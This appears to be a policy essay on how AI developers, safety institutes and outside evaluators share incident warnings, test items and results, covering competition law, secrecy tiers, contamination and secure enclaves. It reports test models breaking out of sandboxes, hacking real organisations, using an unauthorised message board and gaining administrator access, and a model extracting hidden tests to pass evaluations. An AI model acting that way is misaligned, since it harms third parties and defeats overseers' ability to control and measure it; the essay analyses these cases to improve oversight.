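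The other break-ins took place during tests with Irregular, a security company that evaluates models for developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that its models were told they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left a connection open. The models attacked real organisations, which they mostly treated as part of the exercise. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) also linked Meta's and OpenAI's cases to Irregular, and Google's case followed in September.

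According to a post by OpenAI (2026) on 4 August, models from OpenAI and another developer also went beyond the limits of a hacking test run by the British safety institute, which had deliberately allowed internet access. The institute identified 19 such events, two of which involved an OpenAI model.

| Developer and test | When it happened | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|---|
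| Anthropic, with Irregular | From April | 23–24 July | Affected organisations from 27 July, the public on 30 July |
| Google, with Irregular | May | Late July | The public on 18 September |
| Meta, with Irregular | Probably May | Late July | The public by 7 August |
| OpenAI, with Irregular | Probably May | 29 July | The public on 4 August |
| OpenAI, its own test (Hugging Face) | Break-in from 11 July, early signs in late May | Alert on 19 July, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face detected it and went public on 16 July; OpenAI came forward on 21 July |
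| OpenAI and another developer, British institute's test | 25–28 July | OpenAI on 3 August | The public on 4 August |

Some of these dates are uncertain. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) dates the incidents with Irregular to May, although Anthropic's earliest was in April. TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing* dates Meta's to July. It also quotes Irregular as saying that it notified all the relevant developers in late July and that the affected organisations had been contacted, but does not say when those organisations were contacted.

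In most of these cases, the developer took longer to discover the incident than to announce it afterwards. Anthropic discovered its earliest incident after about three months and published it six days later. Google is the exception, as it said nothing publicly for roughly seven weeks after Irregular told it about the break-ins. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* reports that Google had notified the authorities but confirmed them publicly only after a Wall Street Journal report.

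Google said it had no need to announce the three incidents because its safety checks had worked as intended, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026). Its model had stopped in all three. Anthropic had already revealed the open connection on 30 July, so Google's silence may not have put anyone in further danger, but it deprived other developers of evidence. Anthropic had noticed that its newest model stopped once it recognised a real target, while an older one carried on. It was cautious about drawing conclusions from only three incidents, and Google's three could have helped to show whether this was a pattern.

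Irregular says that all four companies' cases came from the same issue. Constantin argues that the story is therefore about a single supplier rather than four developers losing control of their models. That is largely right for the Irregular cases, although the models still behaved differently once they had signs that their targets were real. It doesn't apply to the Hugging Face case, where the models broke out of OpenAI's own environment. If the developers had entered their cases in a shared record, outsiders could have seen in August which ones shared a cause.

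### What an earlier warning could have changed

The first missed opportunity was inside OpenAI. In late May, one of its teams noticed an agent communicating through an unauthorised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. When a related security problem came up on 5 July, the leaders who handled it did not understand how significant this was. A company cannot share a warning through a platform until the warning has reached the right people inside the company.

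But suppose OpenAI had told the other Forum members in early June that models were finding ways out of isolated tests. Others could then have searched their own records. Anthropic did this after OpenAI's public announcement in July. It began its review on 23 July and had identified three incidents by the next day, although they involved only six of 141,006 test runs, or about one in 23,500. Nobody is likely to come across those six by reading a few transcripts at random. The same search in June would probably have exposed the open connection about seven weeks earlier, and might have prevented whichever incidents had not yet happened. (A later search covered 481 million transcripts. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports four incidents in all, every one in tests that the same partner had built.)

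A warning from Hugging Face could also have helped OpenAI. Hugging Face was dealing with the break-in by 16 July, but the agents were still active inside OpenAI's network until 19 July, when they gained administrator access to a group of its research computers. OpenAI didn't make the connection from Hugging Face's public post, presumably because a general description could have fitted any attacker. If Hugging Face had been able to send technical traces of the attack to all the large developers in confidence, OpenAI might have made the connection a few days sooner.

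Hugging Face also needed help from developers. It first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker and blocked the work. Hugging Face had to use an openly available model instead. OpenAI later gave Hugging Face access to its programme for trusted security users. A platform with an emergency contact at each developer could have arranged this access on the first day.

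The British institute started its test on 25 July, the day after Anthropic identified its incidents. A warning about accidental internet access would not have helped, since the institute had switched access on deliberately. But Anthropic also learned that a prompt should explain clearly which systems are off limits. The institute had named several systems as out of scope without telling the models how they could use the internet, and later identified this as a possible cause. It would be a lot to expect a developer to work out that lesson and share it within a day. Sharing it would also have required a channel that did not exist, because the Forum is made up of developers, the Network is made up of governments, and Irregular belongs to neither.

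The institute was not especially quick to warn OpenAI either. It detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but told OpenAI only on 3 August. Six days is a long time if the other developer is running similar tests, though it might be reasonable if the institute first had to work out which events mattered.

There is some evidence of private warnings. OpenAI says that Irregular notified it on 29 July and also told it about related incidents at other developers. Press accounts describe Irregular as the source of the warnings, but Anthropic says it discovered its own incidents and informed Irregular on 27 July. These accounts are compatible, and Anthropic's message may well have prompted Irregular to contact the other developers. If so, the warning reached OpenAI within two days because it and Anthropic happened to use the same supplier.

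No warning sent through the Forum is publicly known, but this is weak evidence that none was sent, because the Forum's exchanges are confidential. However, Anthropic says it began its review in response to OpenAI's public disclosure, which suggests that no private message had prompted it to look earlier.

Companies outside the Forum depend on public information. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that three days after OpenAI's announcement, John Schulman, chief scientist at the rival company Thinking Machines, publicly asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know, for instance, whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking. OpenAI promised a public technical report and published it on 26 August, five weeks after its first announcement. Arnold and Llerena think the public discussion in the meantime improved the investigation, because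 experts at other companies and universities asked questions that OpenAI would have to answer. A confidential channel is therefore most useful in the first few days, and a full public account can follow once it no longer helps attackers. The Paris Declaration's promise of early warning could give governments a role in sharing warnings, though close allies may share the most sensitive ones only with each other.

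The incidents have at least prompted cooperation on the rules for running dangerous tests. Anthropic now expects outside testers to meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without safeguards. Irregular is writing a paper on containment and safe testing, with OpenAI's participation. OpenAI promised to review its approach to outside testing, including when to allow internet access, how to handle passwords, when to stop a test and whom to notify. It also said it would bring together national institutes, independent evaluators and other developers to strengthen shared practices for high-risk tests.

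### What competitors may tell each other

Developers that share warnings are also competitors, and competition law limits what they can agree on. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, examines the American rules. The Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts normally judge an agreement by the "rule of reason", weighing its benefits for competition against its harms. But they usually condemn some types without hearing any justification. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up markets or limit output.

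Felstead applies these rules to several kinds of cooperation, including four versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett in which developers pause work on dangerous models:

| What the developers do | Probable treatment under US law |
|---|---|
| Share incident reports or test each other's models | Probably lawful under the rule of reason |
| Share future prices, launch dates or customer data | Risky, because it can help them coordinate |
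| Pause independently, with no agreement | Little risk |
| Sign a contract to pause whenever one of their models fails a safety test | High risk, because it limits output |
| Each promise a common auditor to pause if any developer's model fails | Still risky, but with a better argument for the rule of reason |
| Pause because a law requires it | No violation |

The wording of a warning can therefore matter. "Our models got out of this test environment, so check your network settings" is about safety. Adding "We are fixing this and will launch in November instead of September" would also give competitors a launch date, which they don't need in order to check their settings.

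The law is more of an obstacle in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, in which two developers would both do better if they delayed their flawed models. They could sign a contract to delay, but a court might condemn it as a limit on output. In September 2026, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, and Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, endorsed the idea. On Felstead's reasoning, each company could slow down independently with little legal risk, but a joint timetable would carry serious legal risk without a law to support it.

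Felstead suggests that Congress could extend the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which already requires courts to judge many joint research projects under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the authorities of such a project can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. But the act excludes agreements that restrict the marketing or supply of products. Felstead proposes a narrow exception for safety pauses that are transparent, limited in time and open to review.

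Congress could also pass an exemption for sharing information about AI risks, modelled on a 2015 law that lets companies exchange information about cyber threats. The Law Reform Institute has drafted one. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission could act without Congress. They withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024 and could issue new ones that explicitly protect safety research. New guidelines would be quicker, but private parties could still sue, and a later administration could withdraw them.

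Companies can already ask the Department of Justice how it would respond to a planned arrangement. Felstead suspects that they have not done so because the department might decline to state its intentions and leave them more worried. Even a favourable answer would not stop the department from taking action later.

Fear of competition law probably explains only a small part of the delays in 2026. Felstead himself thinks most safety cooperation would survive a legal challenge. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models in 2025, and the Forum's agreement has been in force since March of that year. Neither company mentioned competition law when it explained the timing of its disclosures. An exemption like the one for cyber threats would remove most of the remaining doubt about sharing warnings, but it would be much less certain to cover a joint pause, the kind of cooperation that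 most needs legal protection.

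## Which information can be shared and which is withheld

Apart from competition law, four concerns keep AI tests and their results secret. Suppose the British institute tests an unreleased model with 200 questions about dangerous viruses, and the model answers 140 correctly. The developer doesn't want competitors to learn how good its next model is. The institute doesn't want developers to see the questions, because a model trained on them would score well without being any more capable. The public needs the answers kept from anyone who wants to start an epidemic. A government may want to keep the model and its score from other countries until it has strengthened its own defences.

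| What is secret | Who can agree to share it | When the reason for secrecy ends | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets, such as an unreleased model's abilities | The developer | Often at release | Confidentiality agreements and redaction |
| Hidden test items | The evaluator | When the evaluator retires the test | Keeping items back, and a developer's promise not to record them |
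| Knowledge that helps someone cause harm | Whoever holds it, on the public's behalf | Possibly never | Vetting recipients, or describing the material without releasing it |
| Matters of national security | A government | When that government decides | Security clearances and agreements between governments |

One remedy can't replace another. The virus questions would be just as dangerous if the developer gave up all its trade secrets. The test would be safer if the developer promised not to record the questions, but someone could still steal them from the institute.

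Hidden items can also leak to the model during the test. When METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model used its intermediate submissions in one task to reveal hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR was estimating the length of task, measured in human working hours, that the model could complete with a 50% success rate. The estimate was about 11 hours if such attempts counted as failures and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR considered neither figure robust.

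### Two questions and three tiers

Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, offers a way to decide what the British and American institutes should pass on to the Network. ("AISI" stands for AI safety institute.) If a piece of information would be useful to share, she asks two questions about it:

1. Is it proprietary or otherwise sensitive?
2. Could a leak advance AI capabilities or increase risks to national security?

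Each answer can be yes, no or unclear. If both answers are no, the information is a "No Brainer", and the institute should share it by default. If either answer is yes, the information is "High Trust", and the institute should keep it from the Network for now but might share it with a particular ally. Anything else is in a "Gray Area", where the institute decides case by case.

| Item | Proprietary? | Harmful if it leaks? | Tier |
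|---|---|---|---|
| Test software such as Inspect | No | No | No Brainer |
| An institute's own questions on biological weapons, with answers | No | Yes | High Trust |
| A method of elicitation | Usually not | Unclear | Gray Area |
| A score from before release, shared before release | Yes | Possibly | High Trust |
| The same score, shared after release | Unclear | Unclear | Gray Area |

Thurnherr herself assigns the software, the elicitation method and both scores to these tiers. She doesn't list biological questions separately, and she puts test tasks in general in the Gray Area, along with other details of method. But answers that explain how to make a weapon would be dangerous in the wrong hands, so they move up a tier under her second question.

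Thurnherr writes that leaked elicitation methods could help malicious actors bring out a model's dangerous abilities, which seems to be a reason to withhold them, yet she leaves them in the Gray Area. The term "elicitation method" is too broad. It covers harmless advice, such as allowing two hundred commands instead of fifty, as well as prompts that reliably get a model past its safeguards, which an attacker could use directly. Thurnherr acknowledges that her categories need to be divided further.

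The line between "before release" and "after release" has also become less clear. According to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 but gave access only to approved partners. Competitors outside that group could not measure its abilities themselves, so they would still learn something new from a test score. If a developer keeps a model for its own research and never releases it, the model's score might stay in the top tier permanently.

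A more serious gap is that neither of Thurnherr's questions covers contamination, which distorts a score when the model has seen the test or close copies of it in training. Suppose the Canadian institute writes 200 questions about medicine doses. They contain no company's secrets and would not help an attacker, so the institute should share them by default. But if one of the nine other members carelessly posts them on a public website, later models may train on them, which would make the test much less useful.

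Her framework could also keep the institutes from hearing about an incident in time to act. She puts definitions of incidents in the lowest tier, so the institutes could agree on what counts as one, but she puts detailed reports of cyber incidents at developers in the highest. The Network would therefore not receive the technical traces that might have helped OpenAI recognise the attack on Hugging Face sooner, although it might receive a less detailed report.

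### Starting from openness

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, the Canadian institute's essay for the Seoul meeting, makes openness the default and recommends "selective disclosure" for the exceptions. Evaluators should at least publish the purpose of the test, the method, the model version and settings, the uncertainty and limits of the result, and any conflict of interest. They should consider withholding three things:

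- datasets with dangerous contents;
- findings about how to defeat a model's safeguards;
- test items that developers might use in training.

How much to withhold depends on the audience. Suppose an evaluator finds that a model will explain a cyberattack when asked in Swahili. She could tell the public that the model's safeguards are weaker in Swahili and describe the test in general terms. Trusted bodies, such as governments or independent overseers, could receive more detail under suitable controls. The developer would need the exact prompts to fix the problem.

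The Canadian guidance names the Network's members as possible recipients of jailbreak methods, provided the evaluator sends the methods securely. Thurnherr was more cautious and thought the Network in its early form was poorly suited to sharing detailed incident reports. The two texts discuss different material, so they don't directly contradict each other, but they differ on how well ten governments can keep information secret.

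The guidance deals with contamination, which the framework misses. But the guidance's advice on withholding does not cover trade secrets or a government's wish to keep a model from its allies, both of which are central to the framework. An institute that followed only the guidance could decide to publish a model's settings and then discover that its agreement with the developer forbids publication.

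### Repeating a test without publishing it

Other people can fully repeat an institute's test only if they have its items, prompts, settings and scoring rules. They may then find mistakes the institute missed, such as the wrong file name in the Network's hacking exercise. But if the institute publishes all of this, developers may train on it and attackers may learn from it. Several compromises are possible, and each has a different drawback.

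An institute could share its method but withhold the questions. A second institute would then write its own 200 virus questions to the same specification. If the model again scored about 70 percent, this would be better evidence than running the same questions twice, because mistakes in the first set would not carry over. But if it scored 55 percent, the institutes couldn't tell whether the new questions were harder or the first set was faulty. They also couldn't compare results question by question, which helps to trace the cause of a difference. And the second institute would have to repeat most of the work of building the test, which sharing is supposed to avoid.

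For dangerous datasets, the Canadian institute suggests that evaluators explain how they created and checked the items, provide general data about them, and perhaps include some harmless synthetic examples. Readers might learn that virologists wrote the questions, a second group checked them, and experts usually score 60 percent. They could then judge whether a model's score of 70 percent was worrying, but they could not find errors in the answer key.

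**Publishing only some of the items.** Suppose an institute publishes a random half of 200 harmless items and hides the rest. A year later, a new model solves 85 percent of the published items and 70 percent of the hidden ones. That gap is about 2.5 times its standard error, so the model has probably seen the published items or something like them. The better estimate of its ability is therefore 70 percent. If the institute had hidden only 20 of the 200 items, the same gap would be about 1.7 times its standard error, which is inconclusive.

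Developers can also use published items to generate similar questions for training, which may raise a model's score on the hidden items too. This would shrink the gap between the public and hidden scores and make contamination harder to detect. The Canadian institute therefore thinks that only withholding a large proportion of items can reduce the risk substantially, but it doesn't specify the exact amount. An evaluator can also add a canary string, a unique piece of text that lets developers filter the file out of their training data and helps others detect whether they did. The string doesn't help if someone copies the questions without it or translates them.

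Hidden test items are still exposed whenever an evaluator sends them to a model on a developer's servers. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice promise not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluator's express permission. Evaluators mostly have to trust such promises, although technical methods could reduce the need for trust.

Delaying publication works well for secrets that expire. Once customers can use a model, its score on a mathematics test is no longer very valuable to competitors. An evaluator can also publish old test items after replacing them, although it can then no longer reliably compare new models with old ones on the same test. But a working method of making a virus more infectious will still be dangerous in ten years. Even trade secrets may stay confidential after a model's release. In its review of OpenAI's work on gpt-oss, an openly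 released model, METR (2025) removed a comparison between OpenAI's published paper and an earlier draft because OpenAI still considered the draft confidential.

**Giving different people different access.** Only this compromise lets another institute repeat a dangerous test exactly. Three institutes could hold the virus questions, run them separately and publish only their scores and how closely those scores agreed. The public couldn't check the questions, but it would be relying on three institutes instead of one. The arrangement depends on who counts as trustworthy, and governments and scientists may disagree about that.

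### Who decides what an outside tester may publish

An evaluator who knows what is safe to publish may still lack permission to publish it. Developers usually give outsiders early access under a non-disclosure agreement, which may let the developer review the evaluator's report.

According to METR, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish anything based only on public information. The two organisations had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential material and not judge the conclusions, and METR changed none of its conclusions as a result of the review. METR considers such reviews reasonable because it is useful for developers to share technical details in confidence, but it told readers not to treat the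 evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The known changes have been small. Lucas Sato of METR listed what it had redacted from its report on GPT-5: details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report to OpenAI. He said the redactions did not affect the report's conclusions or tone. METR's conclusions also stayed the same in the gpt-oss case, but readers lost some evidence of how OpenAI had responded to one of METR's recommendations.

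These accounts are reassuring, but they come from an organisation that needs the developers' cooperation, and they cover only reports that were published. An evaluator may also soften a report before the company sees it. METR is unusually frank about this in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to internal models and information. METR left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that were not especially relevant to its assessment. It also avoided inviting conspicuous comparisons between the companies, and set a fairly high bar for challenging their redactions.

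The terms for that report were better than METR's earlier ones, since the companies could redact non-public information about themselves but had no right to approve the report as a whole. They could also withdraw silently before approving the release of any of their information. If six companies joined an assessment and the two with the worst results withdrew, the published report would cover only the four with better results, and outside readers would not know that any had withdrawn. The terms of METR's pilot allowed this, though there is no sign that it happened.

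*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) considers stricter terms for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. The company could redact certain kinds of sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. Dario Amodei has proposed similar limits, under which a company could remove material that was security-sensitive, legally privileged, commercially sensitive or confidential to a third party. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction mattered to the conclusions. If an agreement let the company block publication altogether, the evaluator could still disclose the purpose and dates of the assessment.

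That would prevent silent withdrawal, because readers would see that an assessment had taken place and that its findings were missing. But "commercially sensitive" is a broad term. In its ordinary sense, it covers a finding that a company's monitoring system misses half of all dangerous actions, since customers might leave. The limit therefore works only if the evaluator, or another independent party, can reject a company's claim that information is commercially sensitive. Charnock and colleagues recommend detailed public reports at least every three months.

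Existing practice varies widely. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that rates developers' safety practices, collected the following terms in late 2025, partly from the companies' answers to a survey. The terms may have changed since.

| Developer | What outside testers could publish |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | Their own findings, after company review and possible redaction |
| OpenAI | Work done before release, after review and approval; independent tests of a released model, without approval |
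| Google DeepMind | No publication rights described; company staff wrote the reports, without naming the testers |
| xAI | Their own findings, after company review or possible redaction |
| Z.ai | Their own findings, without approval once the model was out |

The institute found no mention of outside testing for the Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba models it examined. OpenAI also had the final say on what its system cards (the documents developers publish about a new model) said about outside tests. Results of such tests appear most commonly in system cards, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that the cards often mention unnamed testers and give few details of method.

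Researchers can avoid company review by testing a public model without any agreement. But as Adan and colleagues note, researchers who do this risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which has led to calls for a legal "safe harbour". They also can't test a model before release, when a warning would be most useful.

Safety institutes are under similar pressure. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that the British institute relies on developers' goodwill. If it gave a company's secret to nine other governments and one of them leaked it, the company could refuse to give the British institute its next model, even though another member was at fault.

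### Smaller circles

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who hold a secret. If each institute independently has a 2 percent chance of leaking a document in a given year, the chance of at least one leak is about 4 percent with two institutes and about 18 percent with ten. Sharing with one more institute may also bring little benefit if it has neither the staff nor the model access to use the document. Members therefore have a reason to share sensitive material with one or two capable partners first, and sometimes to stop there.

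The UK and Canada have made an arrangement of this kind. They renewed their AI security partnership on 13 October 2026, during a visit to London by the Canadian AI minister, Evan Solomon, according to Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) sets out three areas of work:

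- The two countries will collaborate on security standards that work together.
- They will share more information, and use "appropriate Five Eyes channels for sensitive reporting".
- Their technical cooperation will include regular exchanges on the abilities of advanced models, new risks and evaluation methods. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations.

The announcement does not define "sensitive". The Five Eyes alliance is an obvious choice for sharing sensitive information because its members already have secure channels and long experience of protecting each other's secrets. But only four of the Network's ten members belong to it: Australia, Canada, the UK and the US.

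The UK's agreement with Australia in May 2026 suggests a similar division. The two institutes are to share information on what advanced models can do, while the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology mentions the wider Network as a way to develop and share best practice. This roughly fits Thurnherr's framework, in which everyone receives methods but only a few receive sensitive findings.

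Even close allies may not get access to new models. In September, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from the British institute because it wanted to make sure that American systems were secure first, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Business Standard reports that the US government had blocked Anthropic earlier in the year from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. The British institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but its director wrote that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1.

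The British institute kept its access, and in October it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. But national security had become a separate obstacle that neither a careful institute nor a willing developer could remove on its own.

The wider Network can still share useful material: software, test methods, definitions, standards and many results for public models. None of its three joint exercises appears to have used an unreleased model, so it could have run all of them under these restrictions. It may also get more practical help. At the end of November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he was opening up the British institute's expertise to other countries. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* promises details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting.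 Expertise is much easier to share than secrets, because the British institute can teach Kenyan testers to run the hacking test without telling them anything about an unreleased model.

Members outside the smaller circles may be the last to hear about a danger that affects them. If Canada and the UK discovered that the safeguards of a model already used in Nairobi's hospitals failed in Swahili, they might consider the details too sensitive to share with Kenya. They could still tell the Kenyan institute to check the model's safeguards in Swahili, without sending any prompts or scores. The institute could then look for the flaw with the shared software. It could not do this for an unreleased model, because it would have nothing to test.

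## Testing a closed model without revealing the test or the model

When an outsider tests a closed model, at least one side usually has to trust the other with a secret. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that such tests need mutual privacy to be reliable, meaning that the developer does not learn the test and the evaluator does not learn the developer's secrets.

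They define the problem with sets. D is everything the developer wants to hide, and N is everything the evaluator needs from the developer. There is a privacy problem if D and N overlap, and it is mutual if the developer also needs something the evaluator wants to hide.

In the hacking test described earlier, the evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack would show little of its ability. The developer wants to keep that version away from outsiders. It also needs to know that the evaluator is staying within the agreed limits. The simplest way to check is to read all the model's inputs and outputs, which include the test. The incidents of 2026 made the need for this oversight more pressing. Anthropic discovered its models' break-ins by searching the records of its hacking tests, which required being able to read them.

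### Who learns what

| Arrangement | What the developer learns | What the evaluator learns | Who has to trust whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| The evaluator queries the model through the developer's service | Every question and answer | The answers | The evaluator trusts the developer not to keep the questions or switch models |
| The developer runs the evaluator's test | The whole test, including the scoring | Whatever the developer reports | The evaluator trusts the developer to run the test honestly |
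| The evaluator receives a copy of the model | Only what the evaluator reports | The model itself | The developer trusts the evaluator to keep the model safe |

Evaluators usually query a closed model through the developer's service, so the developer can read their questions. Some developers offer certain customers "zero data retention", a promise to store nothing. Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get these terms and how anyone could verify that developers keep to them. The makers of ARC-AGI, a collection of puzzles for AI models, therefore tested OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set and kept their fully hidden puzzles off the company's servers.

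A developer that can recognise a test can cheat on it even if the questions are hidden. Volkswagen fitted cars with software that detected official emissions tests from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, and ran the emission controls fully only during those tests. An AI developer could cheat more easily, because it usually knows when a test is taking place and controls the system that answers. It could use a more cautious model for the test than the one it sells.

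If the developer runs the test itself, the evaluator's position is even weaker. This is acceptable for public benchmarks, because the questions are not secret and others can repeat the test after release. The evaluator's position is strongest when it has its own copy of the model, which is easy to get if the developer has released the model openly, as with Llama 3.1 in the Network's pilot exercise. But the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of a leading closed model are very valuable. In *Double Blind Evals*, Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026) say they know of no case in which an outside evaluator received such weights unencrypted to protect a benchmark.

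### Hidden questions and a public practice set

The most practical remedy is to publish some questions and hide the rest. MLCommons, a non-profit that develops AI benchmarks with companies and universities, does this with AILuminate, a test of how chatbots respond to dangerous or otherwise undesirable requests. The questions cover twelve kinds of hazard, from violent crime to bad medical advice. Ghosh, Luger and colleagues (2025), in *AILuminate*, describe how MLCommons divides its English prompts:

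- 1,200 practice prompts are public;
- another 10,800 practice prompts are available on request;
- 12,000 official prompts, which determine a model's grade, are confidential;
- an unspecified number of reserve prompts can replace official ones.

MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* calls all 12,000 practice prompts public, but the downloadable set contains only the 1,200.

MLCommons drew the practice and official prompts at random from the same pool, so a gap between a model's scores on the two can reveal contamination, as described earlier. Suppose a chatbot gives unacceptable answers to 5 percent of the official prompts and 4 percent of the practice prompts. With 12,000 prompts in each set, that gap is about 3.7 times its standard error and suggests that the developer trained on the practice set. Within a single hazard, where each set has 1,000 prompts, the same gap would be about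 as large as its standard error and would prove nothing. (Some prompts are variants of one another, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.)

MLCommons also hides which language models judge the answers. A developer that had the judges could run them on every draft answer and send only those that passed. Its chatbot would get a perfect score, although it would still give any dangerous answers that the judges miss. Developers may not advertise their practice scores, because MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* prohibit publishing any results except the official ones.

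Each official test of a closed model sends the hidden prompts to a developer's servers. MLCommons published reports on 13 systems with the first version, so several companies had probably processed the official prompts by then. MLCommons can bring in reserve prompts when it suspects overfitting, but these are also exposed the first time it uses them. A hidden pool therefore makes cheating slower and easier to detect, but does not keep the evaluator's prompts private from developers.

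### The developer's premises or a neutral host

An evaluator can also work inside the developer's offices or on its internal network, which lets the developer grant deeper access while keeping the weights on its own machines. For example, the evaluator could examine the model's internal calculations or compare versions with and without safeguards.

But those machines belong to the developer. The evaluator can bring her questions on a locked laptop, but she has to send them to the model, where the developer can record them. Bucknall and colleagues make the same objection to several earlier proposals for deep access, which protect the model but not the test. On-site work is better suited to investigations that don't depend on surprise, such as checking whether a company's monitoring works as claimed.

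A neutral host could hold both the model and the test. MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* describes a US program from July 2026 in which some participants submit datasets and others submit models. NIST runs the tests in a closed-off environment and promises that nobody will train on the data. It is starting with models that handle both images and text, tested on tasks in quantum science, genomics and public safety.

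This requires a host that both sides trust, but no new technology. Such a host may be hard to find across borders, since a Chinese developer is unlikely to give its best model to an American agency. A host that stores many companies' models and many institutes' secret questions would also be an obvious target for thieves.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. In effect, it replaces the neutral host with a chip. Suppose the British institute wants to put its 200 virus questions to an unreleased model without showing them to the developer. Following the procedure that Trask and colleagues describe, a test would go roughly like this:

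1. One side rents a suitable computer from a cloud company and starts it with software that both sides have agreed on. The chip contains a secret key from the factory, and the manufacturer publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
2. As each layer of software loads, the chip computes a hash of it, a short fingerprint that changes if the software changes. It signs the list of hashes. This is called attestation.
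3. Both sides check the signature and compare the hashes with the ones they expect. They also check that the report contains a random number they have just sent, which shows that it is not an old report from an honest machine.
4. The developer encrypts its model and the institute encrypts its questions, using keys that only this enclave can open. They send both in, along with the code for running the model and scoring the answers.
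5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it. Nothing runs until both have done so.
6. The enclave runs the test. The chip encrypts everything in memory, so an engineer who copied the memory would get gibberish.
7. Only the agreed result leaves, for example "140 out of 200". The enclave then shuts down, and the chip destroys its temporary key.

If the institute receives only the score, a whole number between 0 and 200, it gets less than eight bits of information, which is too little to leak a question or the model. If it also receives all 200 answers, it can check the scoring, but the developer has to accept that long answers may reveal something about the model.

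When the code under review is itself secret, the developer can black out part of it, provided the enclave confirms that the hidden lines call only functions from an approved list. These functions do ordinary arithmetic and cannot send anything over a network. The institute then knows that the hidden code cannot leak its questions, even though it does not know exactly what the code does.

A hash is useful only if someone knows which software it belongs to. The software should therefore be public, and anyone who builds it from the source should get the same hash. One honest person who gets a different hash and publishes it is enough to expose a substitution. A platform's members could share the work of checking. If each of the Network's ten members had a 30 percent chance of rebuilding the software, at least one would do so 97 percent of the time.

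### From five questions to a Gemini model

Three trials show how far the method has come.

| Year | Model | Test | Time or cost | Main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | GPT-2 | 5 biology questions | 28 minutes, almost all of it spent on agreeing and approving | Both model and questions were already public |
| 2025 | Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, compressed | 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | About 110 times slower than an ordinary AI chip, and 48 times as expensive | The enclave could not use an AI chip |
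| 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Unused AILuminate prompts and a private set from Singapore | Not measured | The testers could not inspect all the code |

In the 2024 trial, staff from Anthropic and the British institute worked with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops PySyft, a program for working jointly on private data. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) reports that the transfer and the test took 71 seconds of the trial's 28 minutes, even though everyone involved was on the same call. The trial used stand-ins for the secret model and questions, and the model's architecture was visible. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) adds that Anthropic could read the evaluation code but not the dataset.

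The second experiment put numbers on the cost. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used an Amazon enclave that ran only on general-purpose processors. Generating 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models. So the enclave roughly doubled the cost, and most of the remaining difference came from the lack of a GPU. (The paper's introduction says that the enclave costs 21.7 times as much as GPU inference, but in its own table that ratio belongs to the processors without an enclave.)

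The enclave's delay would be harder to accept than its cost. Answering all 12,000 official AILuminate prompts with 200 tokens each would take about 15 days and cost $139 in the enclave, compared with a little over three hours and $3 on the GPU.

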